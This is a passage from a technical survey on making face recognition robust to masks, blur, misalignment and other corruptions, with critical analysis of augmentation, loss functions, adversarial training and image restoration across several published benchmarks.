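Covering part of a face during training forces the network to identify people from what remains. To simulate a medical mask, a program can use facial landmarks to draw a coloured shape from the nose to the chin. Every person in the training set should get a mask equally often, because if only some people have masks, the network can treat the mask as a clue to who they are.

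The pandemic provided a large but uncontrolled test of face recognition on masked faces. NIST drew masks on photographs of travellers and compared them with unmasked photographs from visa and other immigration applications. According to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered*, the first round covered 89 algorithms from before the pandemic, and even the best had error rates between 5% and 50%.

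*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020. The median share of genuine pairs rejected was about 25% lower than for the older algorithms, and some developers cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. Even so, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms rejected about 5% of genuine pairs with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face, compared with about 0.3% without masks.

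Ngan and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that some developers had adapted their software to masks. It is weaker evidence for mask augmentation, because NIST tests each algorithm without knowing how its developer trained it. A developer could instead have added a mask detector and compared only the region around the eyes, an approach Ngan and colleagues describe. Better networks or more training data could also have lowered the errors. A direct test would train the same network twice on the same photographs, once with masks drawn on some of them and once without.

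The masks in the test were digital too. A developer who drew similar masks on training photographs would have prepared for almost exactly this test, and might gain less on real masks, which wrinkle, slip and carry patterns. Ngan and colleagues add that a real dark mask may cause a camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes.

When both photographs showed a mask, most algorithms also produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches between different people at the same threshold, presumably because the masks made their embeddings more alike. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant, so the problem is avoidable. A test of mask augmentation that reports only how many genuine pairs pass would not reveal this problem.

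### Misaligned faces

Blur also causes errors before a face reaches the encoder. The detector slightly misplaces the eyes and mouth, so the alignment step produces a crop that is tilted, shifted or the wrong size. In *ARoFace*, Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by making small random changes of this kind to aligned test faces. On IJB-C, which mixes good photographs with poor video frames, ArcFace's true match rate fell from 96.81% to 68.89% and AdaFace's from 97.09% to 19.12%, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The drop came mostly from the low-quality images.

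Their defence adds misaligned copies to the training set. Four numbers θ describe each copy: a rotation, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a change of scale. The program starts from small random values, calculates how the loss would change with each number, and adjusts them to make the face harder to recognise. It then trains the network on the original and the misaligned copy together:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(F_\psi(x),y)+\max_{\theta\in S} L(F_\psi(T_\theta(x)),y)\Big]$$

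T_θ is the change of position, and the set S limits the total movement of the five landmarks. Without that limit, the program could push the face out of the frame. The copy keeps every feature of the person because the transformation only moves pixels.

This training raised the true match rate on misaligned IJB-C faces to 84.50% for ArcFace and 64.52% for AdaFace, and left results on well-aligned faces almost unchanged. On TinyFace, ArcFace's rank-1 accuracy rose from 63.81% to 67.54%. These TinyFace scores are not comparable with the 47.39% that Shi and colleagues measured for an ArcFace model, so gains are meaningful only within one paper.

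Saadabadi and colleagues also tried purely random misalignment, which helped on TinyFace but drastically lowered accuracy on IJB-C and its predecessor IJB-B. They conclude that the method works because it chooses harmful changes. However, their published settings give the size of each adjustment as a random number with mean zero, so half of the adjustments would make the face easier to recognise. This may be a misprint, but if it is not, the variety of the misalignments may matter more than their difficulty.

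### Faces in the style of a target camera

Hand-written transformations cover only the faults that a developer thinks of. A generative model can instead learn from examples what poor images look like. *Controllable and Guided Face Synthesis for Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called CFSM, which trains a generator to redraw celebrity photographs in the style of poorer images while keeping the person the same. The style comes from 70,000 unlabelled faces from WiderFace, a collection for testing face detectors in difficult scenes. Nobody has to identify the people in WiderFace, because each label comes from the celebrity photograph.

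The generator combines the content of a photograph with a style vector z:

$$z = Uo + \mu$$

Here μ is the average style, the ten columns of U are directions in which the style can vary, and o holds ten numbers that set how far to move in each direction. One direction might add blur and another might add the ripple of hot air. The length a of the vector o controls the strength of the change. During training, Liu and colleagues compare the embeddings of the original and redrawn faces and push their cosine similarity towards 0.95 − 0.1a. The target is therefore 0.85 at a = 1 and 0.35 at a = 6, the strongest setting.

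An existing ArcFace model measures that similarity. This safeguard is slightly circular because such recognisers are unreliable on exactly the images that the generator produces. A low similarity could mean that the generator has changed the person's identity, or only that ArcFace can no longer recognise them.

Once the generator is ready, the program draws a random style for each training photograph and adjusts it in one step to raise the recogniser's loss. About half of each batch consists of faces redrawn this way. The next table shows rank-1 accuracy for an ArcFace network trained on 3.9 million photographs. The two middle columns show results for IJB-S searches with surveillance frames, first against good frontal photographs and then against other surveillance frames.

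| Training | IJB-S, against photographs | IJB-S, against surveillance | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redrawn faces | 58.78% | 14.81% | 62.21% |
| Random styles | 61.69% | 18.14% | 62.39% |
| Styles adjusted to raise the loss | 63.86% | 21.38% | 63.01% |

Random styles provide about half of the total gain in these two columns, although Liu and colleagues write that such styles bring no significant benefit on IJB-S. The adjustment helps, but much of the improvement comes from training on faces that look like WiderFace.

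The gain on TinyFace is under one point. The gain is larger on IJB-B, which includes both good and poor images. There, the true match rate rose from 87.26% to 90.95% at a strict false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

CFSM and ARoFace can be compared directly because both papers add their method to the same AdaFace model, with the same 12 million training images. On TinyFace, AdaFace scores 72.29% alone, 73.87% with CFSM and 74.00% with ARoFace. In searches between surveillance frames, it scores 36.71% alone, 39.14% with CFSM and 40.51% with ARoFace. ARoFace therefore does at least as well with four numbers per image as CFSM does with a generative network. Saadabadi and colleagues also report that ARoFace trains 25% faster than CFSM and needs 35% less memory.

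### Corruptions outside the training set

Developers cannot foresee every camera fault, so an augmentation method is more useful if it also helps with corruptions it does not include. Most of the careful work on this question uses photographs of objects. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that networks tend to memorise the distortions they train on, and that training on some kinds of blur may not help with others.

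AugMix is designed to prevent this by varying the altered images widely. It makes three altered copies of an image, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the copies in random proportions and mixes the result with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its predictions differ across the original and two such mixtures.

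Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs of objects altered by 15 types of corruption. They removed from AugMix every operation that overlapped with those corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness, and added no noise or blur. AugMix still lowered the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%, which looks like strong evidence that its benefits transfer to corruptions not used in training.

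Mintun and colleagues question whether removing the exact test corruptions from training is enough. In one experiment, they trained networks without motion blur and tested them on it. Geometric operations such as shifting the image helped a lot, but colour changes did not help at all. The likely reason is that the experiment blended images the way AugMix does, and several shifted copies laid over one another look much like a blurred image, so the networks had in effect trained on something close to the test.

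To measure this closeness, they recorded how a transformation t changes an image's features in a trained network, and averaged the change f(t) over many images. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where A is a large random sample of the method's transformations and c runs over random versions of the corruption. The minimum reflects their finding that a few similar training images are enough. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

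Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from corruptions very different from the usual 15. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, though some still beat ordinary training. Training on one kind of change therefore does help with others, but mainly with those that look similar.

Faces may not follow the same pattern exactly. AugMix relies partly on rotations and shifts, which disturb the alignment that face encoders depend on, and random misalignment did serious harm in ARoFace's tests. The results on TinyFace and IJB-S are encouraging because those images were poor from the start and nobody designed their faults to match the training. But those faults include blur and low resolution, which the blur augmentation and CFSM both imitate, so the results are little evidence of how well the methods handle very different faults.

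In CFSM's results, the effect of variety in the generator's training images is hard to separate from the effect of their similarity to the test set. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the generator on 12,000 unlabelled images from LFW, WiderFace or IJB-S and compared the gains on IJB-S. The gains were largest with IJB-S as the source and smallest with LFW. They attribute this order to the diversity of the three collections, but similarity explains it just as well, because IJB-S was also the test set and WiderFace closely resembles it by their own measure.

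Kang and colleagues suggest training on OODFace's own altered images to make models more robust, but they leave this to future research and do not test it. Training and testing on the same 20 corruptions would probably produce a large improvement, but much of it could come from memorising those corruptions. A fairer test would train on blur, weather and occlusion and keep every kind of noise for the final measurement. Holding out only Gaussian noise would not be enough, because shot noise and speckle noise look so similar to it.

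This requirement applies to claims about unforeseen conditions. A bank that knows its cameras produce grainy images at night has good reason to train its model on images with added grain. It should then test the model on new photographs from those cameras, since the added grain may differ from the grain the cameras produce.

### Augmentation compared with more real data

An alternative to augmentation is to collect more varied photographs. WebFace260M contains about 260 million face images from the web, and researchers often train on two cleaned subsets of it, WebFace4M (about 4 million images) and WebFace12M (about 12 million). Saadabadi and colleagues tested their method, ARoFace, with these two subsets and three other training sets, always using a 100-layer network. The table gives rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace for the four training sets where they report scores both with and without ARoFace.

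| Training set | Loss | Without ARoFace | With ARoFace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, about 0.5 million images | ArcFace | 54.47% | 65.26% | 10.8 |
| MS1MV3, about 5 million | ArcFace | 63.81% | 67.54% | 3.7 |
| WebFace4M | ArcFace | 71.11% | 73.80% | 2.7 |
| WebFace4M | AdaFace | 72.02% | 73.98% | 2.0 |
| WebFace12M | AdaFace | 72.29% | 74.00% | 1.7 |

Augmentation helps most where the real data are scarce. Its gain shrinks as the training set improves, although it never disappears.

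The size of the training set matters less than its content. Switching from MS1MV3 to WebFace4M adds 7.3 points without any augmentation, even though WebFace4M is smaller. Tripling the data from WebFace4M to WebFace12M adds only 0.3 points for AdaFace, less than the 2.0 points from adding misaligned copies to WebFace4M. The table does not show why WebFace4M works better than MS1MV3. It may contain more people, more low-quality images or fewer wrong labels.

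The advantage of better real data over augmentation is even clearer on surveillance video. In IJB-S searches against a gallery with several views of each person, ArcFace scores 57.36% after training on MS1MV2, an earlier version of MS1MV3. Adding ARoFace raises this to 60.66%, while training on WebFace4M instead raises it to 70.31%. Using both gives 71.70%, so the gains partly add up.

Real data on this scale raise privacy concerns, and labelling surveillance faces by hand is very expensive. Unlabelled images may be a cheaper source of variety. Liu and colleagues trained one network on 500,000 labelled celebrity photographs with CFSM, and another on all 3.9 million without it. The first network did better in searches between surveillance frames. The 70,000 unlabelled WiderFace images had improved performance on that task more than 3.4 million additional celebrity photographs did.

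## Robust training: margin losses and adversarial examples

A margin loss such as ArcFace still pushes the model to fit images that nobody could identify, including some that augmentation creates. One remedy is a loss that takes image quality into account. Developers have also changed the training objective by simulating a shift to an unfamiliar kind of image, or by training on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause the largest error.

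### Weighting images by quality

A training image is hard if its embedding lies far from the weight vector of the person it shows. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) argues that a loss should treat hard images differently depending on their quality. A sharp profile photograph may be hard but still contain enough information to identify the person, so the network should learn from it. The network should not try hard to fit an image too blurred to identify anyone.

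AdaFace separates the two cases by the original length of the embedding, which ArcFace discards by scaling. Kim and colleagues noticed that networks trained with margin losses tend to produce longer embeddings for better images. In a sample of about 1,500 training images, the correlation between length and an automatic quality score was 0.52, so length is a rough guide to quality. AdaFace adds only about 1% to the time of a training step.

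The loss converts the length ℓ into a quality score q between −1 and 1, and uses q to set the margin:

$$q=\text{clip}\!\left(h\,\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right),\qquad z_y=s\big[\cos(\theta_y-mq)-m(1+q)\big]$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent embedding lengths, h is 0.33 and m is 0.4. The score z_y replaces the correct person's score in the ArcFace formula, and s is again 64. Training treats q as a constant when updating the network, because otherwise the network might lower its loss by producing short embeddings.

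At q = −1, the formula is the same as ArcFace's, with a margin of 0.4 radians (about 23°). At q = 0, it matches CosFace, an earlier loss that subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle. At q = 1, the angular margin is negative, but the formula subtracts a larger amount from the cosine.

These changes affect how strongly each image pulls on the network during training. The strength is proportional to

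$$(1-P)\,\frac{\sin(\theta_y-mq)}{\sin\theta_y}$$

where P is the probability that the network assigns to the right person. Suppose the network gets two images wrong, so that P is close to zero for both. One is slightly wrong, at 70° from its person's weight vector, and the other is badly wrong, at 110°.

| Quality score q | Pull of the image at 70° | Pull of the image at 110° |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (very short embedding) | 1.06 | 0.78 |
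| 0 (average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (very long embedding) | 0.78 | 1.06 |

A badly misclassified image therefore has more influence on training if it is sharp and less if it is poor. The effect is weaker than the paper's description, which is that unidentifiable images are ignored. Even at the lowest quality score, a badly misclassified image keeps 78% of its normal influence, and an image gets that score only if its embedding is at least three standard deviations shorter than average. At one standard deviation below average, the badly misclassified image has 0.94 times its normal influence, compared with 1.04 for the other image.

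Kim and colleagues compared AdaFace with other losses on 100-layer networks. In the next table, the IJB-C column gives the true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and the last three columns give rank-1 accuracy. The CurricularFace loss puts more weight on hard images as training proceeds, regardless of image quality.

| Training set | Loss | LFW | IJB-C | IJB-S, against photographs | IJB-S, against surveillance | TinyFace |
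|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS1MV2 | ArcFace | 99.83% | 96.03% | 57.35% | not reported | not reported |
| MS1MV2 | CurricularFace | 99.80% | 96.10% | 62.43% | 19.54% | 63.68% |
| MS1MV2 | AdaFace | 99.82% | 96.89% | 65.26% | 23.74% | 68.21% |
| WebFace4M | ArcFace | 99.83% | 97.16% | 69.26% | 32.13% | 71.11% |
| WebFace4M | AdaFace | 99.80% | 97.39% | 70.42% | 35.05% | 72.02% |

AdaFace beats ArcFace on every low-quality test and performs about the same on LFW. Its lead in searches against photographs shrinks from 7.9 points when both are trained on MS1MV2 to 1.2 when both are trained on WebFace4M. The training set matters more than the loss here, since ArcFace trained on WebFace4M beats AdaFace trained on MS1MV2 on all three low-quality tests.

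Some of the lead comes from augmentation. Kim and colleagues trained AdaFace on images altered in three ways, each with a 20% chance: blacking out everything outside a random rectangle, shrinking and re-enlarging the image, and changing its colours and brightness. They note that earlier work on margin losses usually avoided such alterations because they could reduce accuracy.

In a separate experiment with a 50-layer network, augmentation helped AdaFace but not CurricularFace. On a combined score for IJB-S, AdaFace rose from 40.95% to 41.82% with augmentation, while CurricularFace fell from 41.00% to 40.84%. AdaFace was therefore no better than CurricularFace without augmentation. This result fits the paper's argument, because augmentation creates more of the unidentifiable images that AdaFace is meant to handle. It also means that developers should expect little gain from adopting the AdaFace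 loss alone.

How a loss uses embedding length also matters. MagFace, an earlier loss, gives longer embeddings a larger angular margin, which reduces the influence of hard but sharp images. Trained on MS1MV2, it scored 95.97% on IJB-C, nearly a percentage point below AdaFace. AdaFace emphasizes hard, sharp images, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this also gives extra weight to sharp photographs labeled with the wrong name, since these are hard too.

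### Five losses on one network

OODFace includes five 50-layer IResNet50 networks, each trained with a different loss. SphereFace multiplies the angle to the correct person instead of adding to it, and AM-Softmax subtracts a margin from the cosine. The table shows the five networks' accuracy on LFW.

| Loss | Clean | Mean of 20 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Defocus blur |
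|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.53% | 91.17% | 81.77% | 64.73% | 87.65% |
| SphereFace | 99.57% | 90.66% | 80.40% | 65.23% | 86.18% |
| AM-Softmax | 99.18% | 93.03% | 89.23% | 82.50% | 88.67% |
| CosFace | 99.70% | 93.93% | 88.70% | 78.36% | 88.98% |
| ArcFace | 99.67% | 93.30% | 87.05% | 74.51% | 89.10% |

Models trained with AM-Softmax, CosFace or ArcFace are 2 to 3 points more accurate under corruption than models trained with plain softmax, and most of the gain is on noisy images. The five kinds of noise in OODFace account for about three quarters of CosFace's advantage over softmax. On low-contrast images, none of the three losses beats softmax.

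The order of the top three means little. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobFR*, a study of attacks on face recognition, that AM-Softmax and CosFace use the same formula. Yet the two networks differ by 0.9 points on average and by 4 points on salt-and-pepper noise. These differences must come from the size of the margin, the training data or chance, any of which could equally explain the 0.6 points between CosFace and ArcFace.

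Changing the network makes a bigger difference than changing the loss. The five losses differ by up to 3.3 points on corrupted images. Eight networks in OODFace with different designs but the same CosFace loss differ by up to 6.5 points, from 87.47% for the small MobileNet to 93.93% for IResNet50.

This makes AdaFace's lead among OODFace's open models hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues attribute it to the adaptive margin, but the leading models differ in more than their losses. ElasticFace has 100 layers, and TransFace is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ArcFace model in the main comparison uses a variant called IR-SE50 and scores 95.16%, 1.9 points more than the ArcFace network in the table above. That gap between two networks with the same loss is larger than AdaFace's reported lead over ArcFace.

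AdaFace shares the IResNet50 design with the five networks in the table and beats the best of them by 1.3 or 2.8 points, depending on which of its two inconsistent averages is right. But Kang and colleagues list each model's design, loss and size without its training set, so the models may have been trained on different data. If they used the published AdaFace model, it was also trained with augmentation. AdaFace ranks first of the 19 models on brightness, saturation, pixelation and random occlusion, which resemble its training alterations, but sixth on Gaussian noise and ninth on defocus blur. Augmentation is unlikely to explain all of its advantage, because AdaFace also leads on snow, frost and facial distortion. Separating the effect of the loss from that of augmentation would require training one network design on the same altered photographs with each loss.

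### Rehearsing a move to an unseen domain

While AdaFace changes the weight of individual images, meta-learning changes the training objective so that progress on familiar images counts only if it carries over to unfamiliar ones. In *Learning Meta Face Recognition in Unseen Domains*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to domains, which are groups of images that share something, such as the setting or the camera. They want a model that works in a new domain without further adjustment.

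In each training step, their method divides the available domains into pretend sources and a pretend target. With web portraits, passport photographs and video frames, for example, it might treat the first two as sources and the video frames as the target. Methods of this kind usually minimise an objective of the form

$$\min_{\psi}\; L_S(\psi)+L_T\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_S(\psi)\big)$$

where L_S is the loss on the sources, L_T is the loss on the target, and ψ stands for the network's weights. The expression in the second bracket is the network after a trial step of size α that uses only the source images. The program checks how well this trial network does on the target, and calculates how the original weights should change to improve that result. Guo and colleagues call the outcome a meta-gradient and combine it with the ordinary gradient from the sources. The next step may use a different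 split.

Meta-learning favours weight changes that are learned from portraits and passport photographs but also help on video frames. Pooling all the domains would train the network on video frames too, but without favouring such changes. Whether these changes also help on a fourth kind of image depends on how closely it resembles the three used in training, much as with augmentation. Meta-learning also requires the developer to know which domain each training image belongs to.

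Guo and colleagues built two benchmarks for this problem, and *Cross-Domain Similarity Learning for Face Recognition in Unseen Domains* (2021) addressed the same problem a year later. None of OODFace's 19 models uses meta-learning, so its results don't compare meta-learning with AdaFace on noise or fog. A developer could make that comparison by treating each type of corruption as a domain and keeping one type out of training.

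### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst small change to an image instead of a random or typical one. Yang and colleagues write its objective for faces as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\eta\in S} L\big(F_\psi(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad S=\{\eta:\ \lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon\}$$

The perturbation η adds a small number to every colour value of every pixel, and ε is the most that any one value may change. Yang and colleagues set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. ARoFace, the augmentation defence against misalignment, has the same structure but searches over four numbers per image, while the search here covers all 37,632 values of an aligned colour face.

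The usual way to carry out this search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in which the program repeats a small step:

$$\eta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\eta^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(F_\psi(x+\eta^{t}),y))\big)$$

For each value, the program calculates whether a higher or lower number would increase the loss, then moves the value by α in that direction. The projection Π_S cuts back any change beyond the limit. Yang and colleagues use nine steps of one level each. A value that starts at 120 and moves up every time reaches 128 after eight steps, and the projection keeps it there on the ninth. The program then trains the network to identify the person in the altered image. It computes nine gradients to alter the image and one to update the network, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

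PGD training never directly rewards accuracy on the original image. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(F_\psi(x),y)+\beta\max_{\eta\in S}\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the people in the training set. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a network that knows only two people gives the right one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. The clean loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the divergence is 0.09. The clean loss is therefore the larger term when β = 1, but setting β = 6 raises the second term to 0.55, so training mostly pushes the two lists closer together.

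Both methods made networks harder to attack. Yang and colleagues used a 20-step attack similar to PGD to measure the smallest change that made a network reject a genuine pair. The median was 1.7 brightness levels for an ordinary ArcFace network, 9.9 for one trained with PGD and 10.6 for one trained with TRADES. But accuracy on clean LFW pairs fell to between 85.0% and 91.3% for the six networks they trained with these methods.

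There was some reason to hope that this resistance would extend to ordinary corruptions. OODFace and RobFR appear to share 15 ordinary models, judging by the models' names and nearly identical clean accuracies. Those that resist attacks better also tend to do better on corrupted faces, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for attacks that hide a person's identity and about 0.6 for attacks that imitate someone else. But a well-designed network may be better at both, in which case training it to resist attacks need not help with corruption.

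### Accuracy on corrupted faces

Kang and colleagues tested seven adversarially trained networks on corrupted LFW. The table sets them beside the ordinary IResNet50 networks with the same losses.

| Loss | Training | Clean | Mean of 20 corruptions | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Ordinary | 99.53% | 91.17% | 8.4% |
| Softmax | PGD | 90.85% | 78.60% | 13.5% |
| Softmax | TRADES | 90.65% | 80.56% | 11.1% |
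| AM-Softmax | Ordinary | 99.18% | 93.03% | 6.2% |
| AM-Softmax | PGD | 84.57% | 73.93% | 12.6% |
| CosFace | Ordinary | 99.70% | 93.93% | 5.8% |
| CosFace | PGD | 85.53% | 74.63% | 12.7% |
| CosFace | TRADES | 90.43% | 78.12% | 13.6% |
| ArcFace | Ordinary | 99.67% | 93.30% | 6.4% |
| ArcFace | PGD | 87.07% | 76.50% | 12.1% |
| ArcFace | TRADES | 94.92% | 82.80% | 12.8% |

All seven adversarially trained networks are at least 8 points less accurate on corrupted faces than the ordinary softmax network. Six of them are less accurate on clean faces than the ordinary softmax network is on corrupted ones. TRADES preserves more clean accuracy than PGD with the ArcFace and CosFace losses, but not with softmax.

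Kang and colleagues blame the decline on lower clean accuracy. The RCE can be used to test this because it measures the accuracy lost to corruption as a share of each network's own clean accuracy. It is (99.53 − 91.17) / 99.53 = 8.4% for ordinary softmax and (90.65 − 80.56) / 90.65 = 11.1% for softmax with TRADES. If the TRADES network had also lost 8.4%, it would have scored 83.0% on corrupted faces instead of 80.6%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 8 of the 10.6 points between the two networks, and extra sensitivity to corruption accounts for the rest. For ArcFace with TRADES, the extra sensitivity accounts for more than half of the gap.

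Results vary widely between individual corruptions, which the averages don't show. The following table shows how many points each of the two softmax networks loses from its own clean accuracy.

| Corruption | Ordinary softmax | Points lost | Softmax with TRADES | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90.43% | 9.1 | 61.22% | 29.4 |
| Low contrast | 89.92% | 9.6 | 66.46% | 24.2 |
| Random occlusion | 94.05% | 5.5 | 72.39% | 18.3 |
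| Brightness | 99.08% | 0.5 | 84.64% | 6.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.77% | 17.8 | 79.05% | 11.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.73% | 34.8 | 68.31% | 22.3 |
| Defocus blur | 87.65% | 11.9 | 83.90% | 6.8 |
| JPEG compression | 98.96% | 0.6 | 90.19% | 0.5 |

On salt-and-pepper noise, the TRADES network is 3.6 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. This is the only such gain among 140 comparisons, which pair the seven networks with their ordinary counterparts on all 20 corruptions. The gain occurs partly because ordinary softmax handles this noise worse than any of the losses that subtract from the cosine or add to the angle. With the ArcFace loss, TRADES lowers accuracy on the same noise from 74.51% to 66.51%.

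One reason not to expect more is that the training makes only small changes to images, at most 8 levels per colour value. OODFace's mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 levels, and its strongest about 97. An occluding object can change a pixel from white to black. Resistance to the small changes used in training does not guarantee resistance to changes this large.

### Frequency and the collapse on fog

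Breaking an image down into waves of different frequencies suggests a possible explanation for the uneven results. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a cheek, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as eyelashes. Random noise on individual pixels contains far more high-frequency content than a photograph does, while fog is mostly a low-frequency change.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and colleagues, 2019) studied how noise at different frequencies affects general image classifiers. According to the summary in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), such tests added noise one frequency at a time and found that ordinary networks are sensitive to all but low frequencies, while adversarially trained networks are sensitive to low frequencies. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks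 Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that adversarial training makes a network give more weight to an image's low-frequency content.

If this carries over to faces, an adversarially trained network should lose more accuracy than an ordinary one under fog and low contrast, and less under noise and blur. OODFace clearly confirms the prediction for fog and low contrast. Fog lowers the accuracy of the seven adversarially trained networks by 27 to 36 points from their clean accuracy, compared with 7 to 10 for their ordinary counterparts. Low contrast lowers it by 24 to 33 points, compared with about 10.

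The results support the second half less well. Five of the seven adversarially trained networks lose fewer points to defocus blur than their counterparts, but only softmax with TRADES loses fewer to Gaussian noise. The adversarially trained networks also start from a lower clean accuracy, so they have fewer points to lose before they reach chance. Reliance on low frequencies therefore fits the damage from fog much better than it predicts a benefit against noise.

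Yin and colleagues found that frequency does not fully explain robustness. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency perturbations but less accurate on actual fog, with only 46% accuracy at the highest severity. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in natural images.

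The limit on the perturbations may also explain the results at low contrast. OODFace's strongest setting leaves 5% of the original contrast. If the average brightness is in the middle of the range, every pixel then lies within about 6 levels of a uniform grey. A network trained to ignore changes of up to 8 levels may ignore the whole face. Fog also reduces contrast, though less severely. This explanation is inferred from the published settings and assumes that OODFace's networks used the same limit as RobFR's. Training with a limit of 2 levels would test it. If the explanation is correct, accuracy at low contrast should largely recover.

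### Whether the networks are comparable

OODFace follows RobFR's choice of defences and probably reuses its trained networks. RobFR reports clean accuracies of 91.0% for TRADES, 86.2% for PGD with the CosFace loss, and 87.7% for PGD with the ArcFace loss. OODFace's figures for the corresponding networks are 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points lower, which slightly different image preparation could explain.

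Yang and colleagues report using the relatively small CASIA-WebFace dataset for adversarial training. They do not give the design of the adversarially trained networks or the training set of the ordinary ones. The ordinary networks may therefore have been trained on more data, which would also affect the comparison. In the ARoFace experiments, training an ordinary ArcFace network on WebFace4M instead of CASIA-WebFace raised its TinyFace accuracy by 17 points, so the choice of training set could have a substantial effect on difficult images.

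A smaller training set would not easily explain the pattern across corruptions, though. All seven networks lose at least 27 points to fog but at most 1.5 to JPEG compression. They also lose several times as many points to low contrast and occlusion as their ordinary counterparts do, on images that the ordinary networks handle well. Measuring how much of the overall decline comes from adversarial training would require training the same network on CASIA-WebFace without it and testing both versions on the same corrupted faces.

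## Filtering or restoring the image before recognition

A customer who cannot retrain the encoder can still process the image before sending it. The customer can use a simple filter or face restoration, in which a generative model turns a degraded face into a clean-looking one.

Neither filtering nor restoring an image can add information about who is in it. Like the blurring used in augmentation, both can only raise the uncertainty about the person's identity or leave it unchanged. A restoration model has learned what faces look like in general, but its only information about this particular face comes from the image. Processing can still help because a real encoder uses only part of the information in a poor image, and can use more of it when the image looks more like its training photographs. Processing should therefore help most with encoders that handle poor images badly.

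### Filters designed against attacks

Kang and colleagues tested three filters that researchers had proposed against adversarial perturbations. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, the permitted values lie 17 apart, so an original value of 120 and an attacked value of 124 both become 119. Random resizing and padding resizes the image slightly and shifts it within a blank border, so a perturbation computed for the original pixel grid no longer lines up with the image. JPEG re-encoding discards fine detail, including much of a faint perturbation.

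These filters work because an adversarial perturbation is small and precisely arranged, but ordinary noise is neither. OODFace's mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 levels, which is more than one rounding step in the example above. A white pixel from salt-and-pepper noise stays white after rounding.

The measured effects on corrupted LFW images are correspondingly small. The recogniser is the IResNet50 network with plain softmax.

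| Corruption | No filter | Bit-depth reduction | Random resizing and padding | JPEG re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 corruptions | 91.17% | 91.19% | 90.71% | 90.93% |
| Low contrast | 89.92% | 90.92% | 88.79% | 89.13% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.77% | 81.74% | 81.34% | 80.61% |
| Speckle noise | 86.27% | 86.18% | 85.71% | 84.78% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.73% | 64.83% | 64.27% | 66.48% |

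Random resizing and padding lowers accuracy on all 20 corruptions, probably because it disturbs the alignment of the face. JPEG re-encoding raises accuracy slightly on salt-and-pepper noise but lowers it by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each of the other four kinds of noise.

None of the three is a conventional noise filter. The usual remedy for salt-and-pepper noise is a median filter, which removes isolated black and white dots by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. OODFace doesn't include one, so its results show only that filters borrowed from research on attacks help little here.

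### How restoration models rebuild a face

Many different sharp faces look the same after enough blur. A restoration model outputs just one of them, which looks plausible given the faces in its training data. The three models in OODFace select this face in different ways.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior*, built GFPGAN around StyleGAN2, a network that can already generate realistic faces from a list of numbers called a latent code. A first network removes noise and blur from the input. It then produces a latent code for a similar face, along with a set of feature maps that record what is where in the input. StyleGAN2 turns the code into internal features, and GFPGAN adjusts some of these to fit the input:

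$$F_{\text{out}}=\big[\,F_0,\ \alpha\odot F_1+\beta\,\big]$$

GFPGAN leaves one part of StyleGAN2's features, F_0, unchanged. It multiplies the other part, F_1, by α entry by entry (written ⊙) and then adds β. Both α and β are calculated from the feature maps.

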